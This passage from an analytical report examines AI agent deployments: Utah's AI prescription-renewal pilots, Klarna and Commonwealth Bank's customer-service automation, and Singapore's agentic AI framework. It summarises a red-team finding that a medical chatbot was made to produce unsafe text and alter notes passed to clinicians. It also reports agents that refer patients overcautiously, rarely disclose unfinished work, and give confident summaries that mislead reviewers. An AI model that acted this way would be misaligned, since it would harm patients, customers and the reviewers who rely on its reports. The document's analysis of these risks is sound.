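Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied, in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, that Mindgard had tested a different system. He said the pilot's agent identifies the medication from the patient's records and can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. In his view, the researchers had made a chatbot produce unsafe text that authorised nothing. The state broadly agreed. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Pavelle's claim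 that the same attacks would fail in the pilot is plausible but rests on the company's word.

The two sides are partly arguing about different harms. One is unsafe text, which can hurt a patient who follows it. Doctronic told the state that it served tens of thousands of people a day, so its public chatbot's answers matter even if the chatbot never prescribes anything. The other is an unsafe action, such as sending a pharmacy an order for the tripled dose of OxyContin. If the pilot's limits work as described, its agent can't do that, because OxyContin is not on the list and the agent may not change a dose. Ordinary code can enforce both limits whatever the conversation contains, as it enforced the limits on cancellations for the simulated airline.

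The researchers' stronger point is that a malicious user could influence the notes that the system passes to clinicians. According to Axios, this could affect refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. A doctor could then prescribe based on an altered summary. Pavelle replied that a licensed doctor reviews every prescription outside Utah, and that the Utah pilot has strict rules on which medicines are eligible. He added that controlled substances stay excluded whatever a generated note contains.

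That deals with the opioid, but not with a permitted drug for a patient who shouldn't take it. Even a careful doctor may approve the renewal if the summary leaves out a symptom. Seymour Cash, the supervising agent in Project Vend, had the same weakness when it ruled on requests it knew only from Claudius's description. A reviewing doctor should therefore see the pharmacy record and the patient's own answers alongside the summary.

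Pavelle conceded that people might try to get improper doses of drugs on the list, but doubted there was much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. The list also includes sildenafil (Viagra), which people do buy illegally. But it is probably more common for patients to hide a side effect so they can keep a medicine they depend on.

### What staged review can establish

Both companies begin with doctors approving every prescription and end with doctors checking a sample.

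| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
| Doctors review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |
| Conditions for moving on | Consistent safety, with no minimum figures in the contract | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state |

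Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. That would mean far more checking than for the 250 patients specified in the contract.

The number of reviewed cases limits how much a clean record can show. If the agent makes an error with probability p in each independent case, the chance that n cases contain no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

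(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If doctors find no errors among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean 300 errors among 10,000 later patients. After 500 patients without an error, the rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 60 errors among 10,000 later patients. For Doctronic, the upper limit would be 1.2 per cent after 250 patients without an error and 0.24 per cent after 1,250.

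These figures assume a perfect record, but Nolla may move to the next stage with 95 per cent agreement. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10 per cent. Many of those disagreements would be harmless, since two competent doctors can differ over an acne cream. The requirement of no serious adverse events is stricter, but harm can take time to appear, and the first stage may last only four weeks.

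The bound also applies only to the version of the agent that the doctors reviewed. If a company changes the model or its instructions after 80 patients, those 80 cases become weaker evidence. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. If there were no errors in those cases, the bound would be 0.03 per cent for similar patients, but he did not give an error rate.

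Sampling catches common errors more reliably than rare ones. If five patients in one month get an unsuitable prescription by telling the same false story, the chance that a random 10 per cent sample misses all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. Nolla's doctors also review every case with a reported side effect, but a patient who lied to get a drug has little reason to report side effects. Automated monitors can read every conversation, and Doctronic uses one to look for risky behaviour and emergencies.

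### Patients who are not a random sample

The 3/n bound assumes that future patients resemble those whose cases doctors have already reviewed. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites "an unknown self-selection bias in users" as one reason it can't yet judge the safety of AI renewals with confidence. People who volunteer for a new service may be healthier than later patients, or better at explaining their condition.

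Adversarial patients are a bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose one patient in 1,000 lies to get a medicine that the rules don't allow. There is then a 90 per cent chance that the first 100 patients include no such patient, and a 61 per cent chance that the first 500 don't either. The doctors could find no errors and still not know how the agent responds to such a patient. To bound the attack success rate, n has to be the number of attacks the agent has resisted, which may be zero.

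Patients who plan to lie also have good reason to wait until doctors no longer approve each prescription in advance. Once a false story gets someone a prescription, others can copy it, so the error rate can rise sharply without any change to the agent.

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can supply the missing attacks. If the pilot's agent resisted 300 independent attempts of one kind, the upper bound on that kind of attack's success rate would be about 1 per cent. This bound would not cover new kinds of attack, and the tests would have to be run on the pilot's own system instead of the public chatbot.

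Limits enforced in code, such as the drug list, work the same way whoever the patient is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded in its status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" much less likely and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. Adversarial patients are not typical users, so the second assurance is more useful against them.

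### The doctors' objections

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that clinical decisions made without proper physician oversight put patients at risk, and that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians also objected that the state seemed willing to proceed without the necessary guardrails, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026).

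The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, made the sharpest criticism. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

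The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They offered to share the pilot's data with the board and involve it in future proposals, but pointed out that the board's role was advisory.

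In their reply, the officials gave a good reason not to stop the first stage. They were less convincing about the last stage, in which the agent would renew most prescriptions without a doctor's approval. They said the agent's questions mirror a doctor's assessment, but a questionnaire can't measure blood pressure or kidney function.

A pharmacy record shows what a patient collected, whereas a full medical record may also contain test results, a new diagnosis or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. In the state's memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that this fuller history matters most for long-term conditions, which are what the pilot covers. But it also observed that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without the full record. It cited a 2023 scorecard from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy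 foundation, which found that 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Strictly requiring the full record could therefore exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and that it record why any patients decline. This is a reasonable compromise for an honest patient with a stable condition, but it works less well for a patient who is hiding something, because she can decline both.

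The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the agent would have to ask about bleeding and recent or planned procedures, and send the case to a doctor if the patient answered "yes" to any question. The agent would also need current laboratory results on file, which protect better against a false answer than another question would. These proposals suggest that the original list was too broad, even though the state's clinical experts had removed some riskier drugs before launch.

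The state also wanted Doctronic to remove the statement in its terms of service that the company could not be held liable for malpractice. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars such disclaimers from the start. Members of the medical board also helped develop Nolla's pilot, according to KSL.

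The Next Web argues that the FDA should decide whether such systems are safe, because Utah's AI office has a mandate to encourage innovation. The state's Department of Commerce says it has no stake in any company's success. That addresses financial bias, but an office can still be too optimistic about a programme it created.

### The first results

Data from Doctronic's first five months appeared in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the other 9 per cent, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

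The choice between those two figures would decide whether an agent met a 95 per cent threshold like Nolla's, since 91 per cent agreement would fail and 97 per cent would pass. Neither would meet the Utah Department of Commerce's rule for Legion, another company in the state's programme, which needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests. A company should have to define agreement before the pilot starts, because counting a case as a success when either of two doctors approves it will produce a higher score.

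Both figures are well below the 99.2 per cent match with doctors that Doctronic advertised. Doctronic's figure came from comparing treatment plans in 500 urgent-care cases, which is a different task from renewing long-term medication.

The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so they could notice a missing answer but had little chance of spotting a false one.

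After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate risks at worst. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, although it had heard favourable comments about round-the-clock access and support in several languages. At launch, the Utah Department of Commerce had promised to track whether patients took their medicines more regularly and whether costs fell (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

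Doctronic had expected that tens of thousands of patients might use the service in its first year, but seven months after the announcement, its pilot was still in the first stage. Nolla's pilot is too new to have comparable results. Its minimum periods of four and eight weeks prevent it from moving to sampling before 28 December 2026.

Doctronic's agent also turned away patients it could have helped. It declined 28 per cent of renewal requests and referred them to doctors, who considered 31 per cent of those referrals, or about nine in every 100 requests, overly cautious. A referral is much safer than a wrong renewal, but a delay can leave a patient without medicine. The state's memorandum cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

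Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. Doing so may well be right for the nine patients, but the doctors' 91 per cent agreement was measured on the stricter version. If Doctronic loosens the rules, doctors should go back to approving renewals in advance and restart the count.

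## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: handing customers back to people

An agent can hand a difficult case to a person only if the company still employs someone who can take it. Doctronic has doctors for this, but many companies adopt agents to reduce staff. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, both changed their approach in 2025 after finding that they had relied too heavily on agents to replace staff.

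### What Klarna counted and what it claimed

Klarna stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. In February 2024 it published the first month's results of an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent, and customers were as satisfied as those who dealt with people. Klarna equated the assistant's work to that of 700 full-time staff and, as Fortune (2024) reported, expected a gain of $40 million.

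Klarna could count conversations and minutes directly, but it had to calculate the figure of 700 workers. If one person handled one chat at a time for 160 hours a month, 2.3 million chats of 11 minutes would take about 2,600 people. Klarna must have assumed that staff handle several chats at once, or measured the work in some other way. Its forecast of savings was more accurate, at least by its own accounting. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Klarna reported that the assistant saved $39 million in 2024, which The Information considered small compared with the company's boasts.

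Equal satisfaction scores don't show that the assistant does the job as well as a person, because the assistant gets more of the simple questions. Suppose it satisfies 90 per cent of customers with simple questions and 50 per cent of those with complicated ones. If nine in ten of its chats are simple, its average is 86 per cent, only four points lower than if it handled complicated questions as well as simple ones.

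On 8 May 2025 Bloomberg published an interview with Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. He conceded that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human, according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Klarna had begun testing a pool of remote workers who log in much as Uber drivers do. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would replace the few thousand people Klarna was using through outsourcing firms. Many accounts of a U-turn left this out. The workers were not meant to replace Klarna's AI assistant, and Siemiatkowski soon insisted that the company was giving AI more customer-service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*.

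By November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. CX Dive (2025) compared these claims with Klarna's accounts, which showed quarterly spending on customer service and operations rising from $42 million to $50 million in a year. The savings could still be real, because active customers grew by 32 per cent over the same year, so spending per customer fell by about 10 per cent. But the accounts cannot show how much of that fall came from the assistant. In May a spokesperson had also told CX Dive that response times were 82 per cent better and repeat issues 25 per cent lower since launch. These may be the first-month results again, since a drop from 11 minutes to two is 82 per cent.

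Klarna has since settled on using both the assistant and people. In early 2026 Siemiatkowski described an assistant that answers the easy questions and human help as a "VIP experience", with some of the staff recruited from Klarna's own customers, according to CX Dive. He still wanted to reduce both headcount and outsourcing in the long run. CX Foundation (2026) reports his claim that nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the assistant, because the company had cut outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled, but CX Dive's earlier account mentions layoffs. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a separate personal assistant that will buy goods for the customer (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026), so its mistakes could cost more than a poor answer about a payment plan.

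None of these accounts cites difficult or dishonest customers as a reason for the return to people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle complicated questions. A polite customer disputing a payment may need a person more than an angry customer who has forgotten her password.

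### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its enquiries line to find out what callers wanted and pass them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July it announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them because of the bot, American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports. As evidence, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

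Staff told their union that calls were increasing. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about its call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts, apologised and let the staff choose between staying, moving to another job and leaving with a payment. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, management had not allowed for an increase in calls that would last several months.

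The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. The bank's contact centre handles 50,000 phone calls a day, according to Microsoft, which helped build its current system. The 2,000 calls a week that the bot removed are less than 1 per cent of that total, and modest growth in demand would cancel them out. The comparison is rough, since the bot answered only one of the bank's lines. To justify the job cuts, the bank needed to forecast how many calls would remain, which it could not do from the number the bot had removed.

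Even a large fall in calls can save less work than expected. Suppose 50 calls take four minutes each and another 50 take 12. A bot that handles all the short calls halves the number of calls but reduces staff time only from 800 minutes to 600.

ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the reversal followed a rise in calls after the bot's launch. That timing does not show the bot caused the rise, and neither the bank nor the union attributed the increase to difficult callers. As at Klarna, the public evidence points to a management misjudgement.

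The bank has not abandoned automation since. The Queenslander expected it to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year (*Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026), though the article doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of moving work abroad. Willing's *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* (2026) reports that the bank is also spending A$140 million on branches, technology and extra staff, partly so that customers who start a task online can finish it with a person without repeating themselves. Microsoft's promotional feature reports that 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging conversations were resolved within the messaging channel in May 2026. It does not define "resolved", so the figure may include customers who gave up without an answer.

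### What should trigger a handover

Companies can use five kinds of trigger, each of which misses something.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks | "Can I talk to someone?" | Some customers don't know that they can |
| A rule requires it | An insured passenger gives illness as the reason for cancelling | Somebody must have foreseen the case |
| The agent has low confidence | Two orders match the customer's description | The agent can be confident and wrong |
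| The agent keeps failing | A third search finds no order | The customer has already lost time |
| The conversation shows signs of manipulation | The customer cites a promise that no record contains | Honest customers can look suspicious too |

Ordinary code can apply the rules and count the failed searches, so these triggers don't have to depend on the agent's judgement. Commonwealth Bank combines fixed rules with judgement. Microsoft says the bank has a fixed procedure for fraud disputes and transfers customers to a specialist when a conversation is sensitive or their words suggest vulnerability.

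The law gives customers a right to ask for a person in some cases. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This would normally cover a refused loan but not a question about a late parcel. A newer EU directive, in force for consumers since June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance. It lets customers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Outside such rules, customers often depend on a company's own promises, such as Klarna's. CommBank likewise tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers them another channel.

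### What the agent passes on, and to whom

Commonwealth Bank's system gives the specialist the full context of the conversation, and an AI assistant adds a summary and possible replies. For the shop's headphone customer, a useful handover would contain:

- her identity and how the shop verified it
- her request in her own words
- the order record and every tool call so far, including any that failed
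- the reason for the handover and what remains to be decided

The handover should include the agent's tool calls because the agent may have already completed part of the task. If it has issued an £80 refund and the employee sees only an angry message about money, she may issue it again. The handover should also separate what the agent found in the records from what the customer told it.

When no person is free, the agent should give an honest waiting time or book a call back, and the system should save the case so that the customer keeps her place. It should also record when she first asked, since a customer who complains on day 29 of a 30-day refund period should not lose her refund because the shop replied on day 31. The disputed action should stay on hold while she waits. If the agent went ahead whenever the queue was long, dishonest customers could learn to make their requests at busy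 times. Urgent cases need a safe action agreed in advance. For example, a bank's agent could block a card that a customer reports stolen, because staff can unblock it later, and leave the disputed payments to a person.

### The cost threshold

Handing over costs staff time, so a company needs a way to decide when it is worth it. Let p be the probability that the agent will fail on this case, L the cost of a failure and H the cost of a handover. If the agent continues, the expected cost is p × L. If a person takes over and handles the case correctly, the cost is H. The company should therefore hand over when:

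p × L > H, or p > H / L

If a failure costs $60 and a handover costs $6, the threshold is 6/60, or 10 per cent. If a failure costs $600, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, so the same agent could reasonably continue with a small refund and stop before a large one. L should include the customer's losses as well as the company's, because a firm that counts only its own would leave the agent in charge too often.

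People make mistakes too. If the person fails with probability q, the handover costs H + q × L on average, and the condition becomes:

p > H / L + q

If an employee gets 5 per cent of these cases wrong, the threshold in the $60 example rises from 10 to 15 per cent. Waiting also raises it, because a customer's lost half hour counts towards H. So a company may let its agent try more of the harmless cases when the queue is long, but it should not relax the rules for cases that only a person has the authority to decide.

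### Whether agents can predict their own failures

The value of p in the formula must be estimated for each customer, because the agent's average failure rate doesn't show which customers it will fail. If an agent would fail 20 of 100 customers, and the costs are the same as before, the total cost depends on how accurately it identifies those 20.

| Which customers the agent hands over | Handovers | Failures left | Total cost |
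|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | $1,200 |
| Everybody | 100 | 0 | $600 |
| Half of those it would fail, and 30% of the others | 34 | 10 | $804 |
| 80% of those it would fail, and 30% of the others | 40 | 4 | $480 |
| Exactly those it would fail | 20 | 0 | $120 |

An agent that always rates its chance of failure at 5 per cent never reaches the 10 per cent threshold, so it never hands a customer to staff and costs twice as much as having no agent in the decision. An agent that detects only half its failures is still worse than sending everyone to staff.

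The middle rows are close to what Advani's study of false reports in τ²-bench implies. If the scores for false reports and real successes follow bell curves of equal width, the best language-model judge in that study would catch about half the failures while wrongly flagging 30 per cent of the successes, and the simple program trained on the conversations' wording would catch about 80 per cent of the failures. These results are for finished conversations, but a handover has to come earlier, ideally just before the agent changes a record.

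Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better on average at estimating their own chances of success. But a good predictability score is not enough to set a handover rule, because an accurate agent can score well by always reporting that it is certain, which would never trigger a handover. The recent models that Smyth and colleagues tested on file reviews also seldom reported what they had left undone.

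A company can rely less on the agent's self-assessment by estimating p from experience. If staff check 200 exchanges and find mistakes in 36, the failure rate for exchanges is about 18 per cent. That is above the 10 per cent threshold, so the company can send all exchanges to people until the agent improves. Once people handle every exchange, the company can detect an improvement only if it keeps recording what the agent would have done. Staff can compare the agent's proposals with their own decisions, much as doctors did at the start of Utah's prescribing pilots.

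### Customers who can't get out and customers who shouldn't have to wait

Customer-service managers often measure containment, the share of conversations that end without involving a person. CX Foundation warns that service gets worse when raising this figure becomes the goal. An agent can raise it by solving more problems, but also by hiding the option to reach a person. Willing reports a survey, commissioned by the outsourcing company ArvatoConnect, in which 35 per cent of vulnerable customers had reached a human adviser only after significant effort and 15 per cent had not reached one at all. ArvatoConnect has a commercial interest in the subject, but even much lower figures would be worrying for people in financial trouble.

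Klarna's fall in repeat enquiries is open to the same doubt. Customers come back less often when the assistant has solved their problem, but also when they no longer expect it to. A company could tell which happened by contacting a sample of customers a week later, or by checking whether the refunds they asked about arrived.

The opposite error is to hand every unpleasant customer to a person. GPT-4.1-mini transferred impatient simulated customers about five times as often as cooperative ones. An impatient customer with a valid receipt has an easy case, and sending her to a queue will probably make her angrier while someone with a harder problem waits behind her. Rudeness alone is a poor reason for a handover unless it makes the agent more likely to fail or the customer asks for a person.

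Each error needs its own measure. The shop can have staff mark handovers the agent could have dealt with itself, and check a sample of the conversations the agent kept. Reducing one error will usually increase the other. If 1,000 customers a day write to the shop and each handover takes 12 minutes, a rise in the handover rate from 10 to 15 per cent adds ten hours of work a day.

### A second chance for dishonest customers

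A customer who cannot get a forbidden refund from the agent may try the staff. An employee who is tired or doesn't yet know the rules may approve what the agent refused. If each employee wrongly approves 5 per cent of such requests, and the customer speaks to ten of them, the chance that at least one approves the refund is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. Staff can often override the system too, so one mistake may bypass a guardrail that would have stopped the agent every time.

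The agent can make this easier without breaking any rule itself. If it writes "customer was promised a refund" in its summary, the employee may assume the promise was made, even though only the customer said so.

Signs of manipulation are therefore an uncertain reason to hand a customer to a person. In the threshold formula, q is the chance that the person who takes over decides wrongly, and when the customer is a persuasive liar, that person may be more likely to err than the agent. When the delivery record settles the question against the customer, the agent should refuse and give the reason. A person is more useful when the evidence is missing or disputed, if they can see something the agent couldn't, such as a photograph of the damage.

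The shop should attach each refusal to the order, so that the next employee sees it whichever channel the customer uses. The code that limits the agent's refunds should also limit the staff's, and a second employee should have to approve any exception and record why. An honest customer may come back several times because the first answer was wrong, so the record should show the evidence behind each refusal to let a new employee correct a bad decision.

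### The staff who take over

When an agent answers the simple questions, staff spend the day on complaints, disputes and people in distress. The union's account of overtime at Commonwealth Bank shows how quickly staff shortages can follow when managers expect too much from automation. Approving an agent's actions is also work. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports doubts about relying on human approval when companies run thousands of agents. A person who has to approve hundreds of refunds a day is likely to start approving them without reading them.

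Summaries save a busy employee time, but they also give her a reason not to look at the records. An agent's confident account of its own work can mislead people, which may be one reason the 451 participants who played customers so often rated failed conversations as successes. An employee with a queue of customers has even less time to question a fluent summary. The shop could show her the order and the customer's messages first, and the suggested reply only after she has decided what to do.

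There is less evidence about skill, and it comes mainly from what companies lost when experienced people left. Leggett argues that Klarna let go staff who knew how the company worked. Kathryn Sullivan had worked at Commonwealth Bank for 25 years and helped test the chatbot's answers before she lost her job, according to ITPro. When the bank reversed the cuts, she decided not to return. The customers Klarna recruits know the service as users, but they will not at first know how to resolve an unusual dispute.

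New staff have traditionally learned on the simple cases that AI agents now take. A company that wants capable staff in two years could keep sending new hires some routine refunds and bookings, even though the AI agent would handle most of these more cheaply.

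## Monitoring after launch: Singapore's framework and what organisations do

A handover to a person helps only when someone, or some rule, recognises that the case needs one. Companies find other failures only if they check what the agent did. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched detailed guidance on this in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May, with small updates in June, and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

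### What Singapore recommends

The first of the framework's four parts is about limiting risk before launch. IMDA tells organisations to consider how likely an agent is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. An agent that can only read records is safer than one that can change them, and a meeting scheduled by mistake is easier to undo than a mistaken contract. Some tasks suit ordinary software better than an agent. Where an agent is used, it should follow the principle of least privilege, have its own identity in the company's records and never hold more authority than the person it acts for. IMDA prefers limits in code to instructions in a prompt, which fits the results from the simulated airline.

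One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to permissions. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible. The password can be reset again, but if an impostor requested the first reset, a second would not undo what he had read in the meantime. A company that sorts actions by reversibility should therefore ask whether it can undo the harm as well as the action itself.

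The second part is about human accountability. Organisations should decide in advance who is responsible for what, and require a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. If no approver can be reached, the action should not go ahead. IMDA also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. The May version therefore recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change a proposal and how quickly they decide.

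A low rejection rate may mean that the agent makes few errors or that the reviewer misses them. A second person could find out which by carefully rechecking a sample. If 3 per cent of the proposed refunds are wrong and the first reviewer rejected only 0.5 per cent, she missed at least five-sixths of the errors.

The third part covers technical controls, tests and monitoring. Tests should show whether the agent completes its tasks, follows the policy, makes the right tool calls in the right order and copes with errors. IMDA wants organisations to repeat these tests and then release the agent gradually. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave AI coding assistants only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging during that phase and is now extending access to other agencies. Utah's prescribing pilots also loosen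 doctors' review gradually.

Finally, IMDA wants organisations to help users act responsibly. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they keep the skills to do the job themselves.

This last part offers little protection against dishonest customers, so the limits and checks in the other parts have to stop them. Stability Solutions, another of IMDA's examples, went further with its first public agent by having employees read every outside message before the agent receives it. That may be feasible for an agent that answers questions about one company's product, but not for a shop with thousands of chats a day.

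### What is voluntary

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, as Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In May the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what conditions would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) did not specify any conditions in its answer, but promised to keep monitoring how each sector uses agents. In August MDDI again described the framework as guidance.

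In its May answer, the ministry also said that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include payments, so a shop that took this literally would have a person approve every refund. But the framework also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount. This is more practical if the shop also limits the total, which Project Vend's $80 limit per order did not do.

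Singapore may tighten its rules. In October a senior minister of state told parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A month later the government was still working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

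IMDA made the testing advice more concrete in October, when it released a starter kit with four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The kit covers both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including what information it opened and whether it kept to its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Companies that would rather hire a tester can choose from five accredited firms (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*). The accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of test.

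American guidance is also voluntary, but the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies to AI systems of every kind. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) summarises the framework's four functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It also describes a 2026 NIST draft on how to plan an evaluation for a particular setting and how to question the resulting evidence. A company could use NIST's guidance to organise its risk management and Singapore's framework to decide which of an agent's actions need approval.

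The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. It requires that people can understand, override and stop the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and keep their logs. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that refunds headphones would normally fall outside the high-risk class, so most shops would still choose their own level of supervision after the duties take effect.

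### What developers do

The best available picture of actual practice is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that had put agents into use and a survey of 306 people who build them. Its main results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so many figures rest on fewer answers.

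Of 60 agents, 68 per cent took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. These figures don't necessarily show close supervision, because the person may be the user. External customers were the main users of 40 per cent of the agents whose developers said who the main users were. In a refund chat, the next person to intervene is usually the customer, and the agent needs only two or three steps to look up an order and pay. A ten-step limit would therefore not keep a dishonest customer from getting a refund, though it can stop an agent from running on unattended.

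The survey's other prominent figure is that 74 per cent of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, meaning that experts, operators or users check whether the output is correct. Only 31 people answered this question, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between 57 and 86 per cent. "Primarily" is also too strong, because respondents could choose several methods, and 52 per cent used a language model as a judge and 42 per cent used fixed rules.

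The sample was also not random, because the researchers recruited respondents mainly through AI events, an online course and professional networks. The results describe well-connected developers in 2025, and companies may have given their agents more freedom since then.

The interviews explain why people do so much of the checking. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. A programmer can run a coding agent's work through automatic tests within minutes, but an insurance agent's mistake may go unnoticed until somebody loses money or a patient's approval arrives late. All the teams that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review. Some had experts review the cases in which the judge had low confidence, and had people check a random sample of the rest.

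### Leaks without an attacker

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) provides some evidence on how far automated judges and simulated users can replace people. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether three agents would leak private information during 12 routine tasks, such as handling refunds, scheduling meetings and preparing handover notes for new employees. None of the simulated users was trying to steal anything.

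Each institute built its own version of the tasks to find out whether the set-up affected the results. The agents worked with realistic email, file and database tools that contained plenty of irrelevant material, so they had to decide what to open and what to pass on. The simulated user had background information but was instructed to answer briefly, so the agent had to ask for what it needed.

Another model judged each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, which covered whether the agent had done the task correctly and whether it had handled data safely. The researchers kept the criteria factual. For example, they asked whether an email disclosed a software access key rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. The judge read the tool calls as well as the agent's final message.

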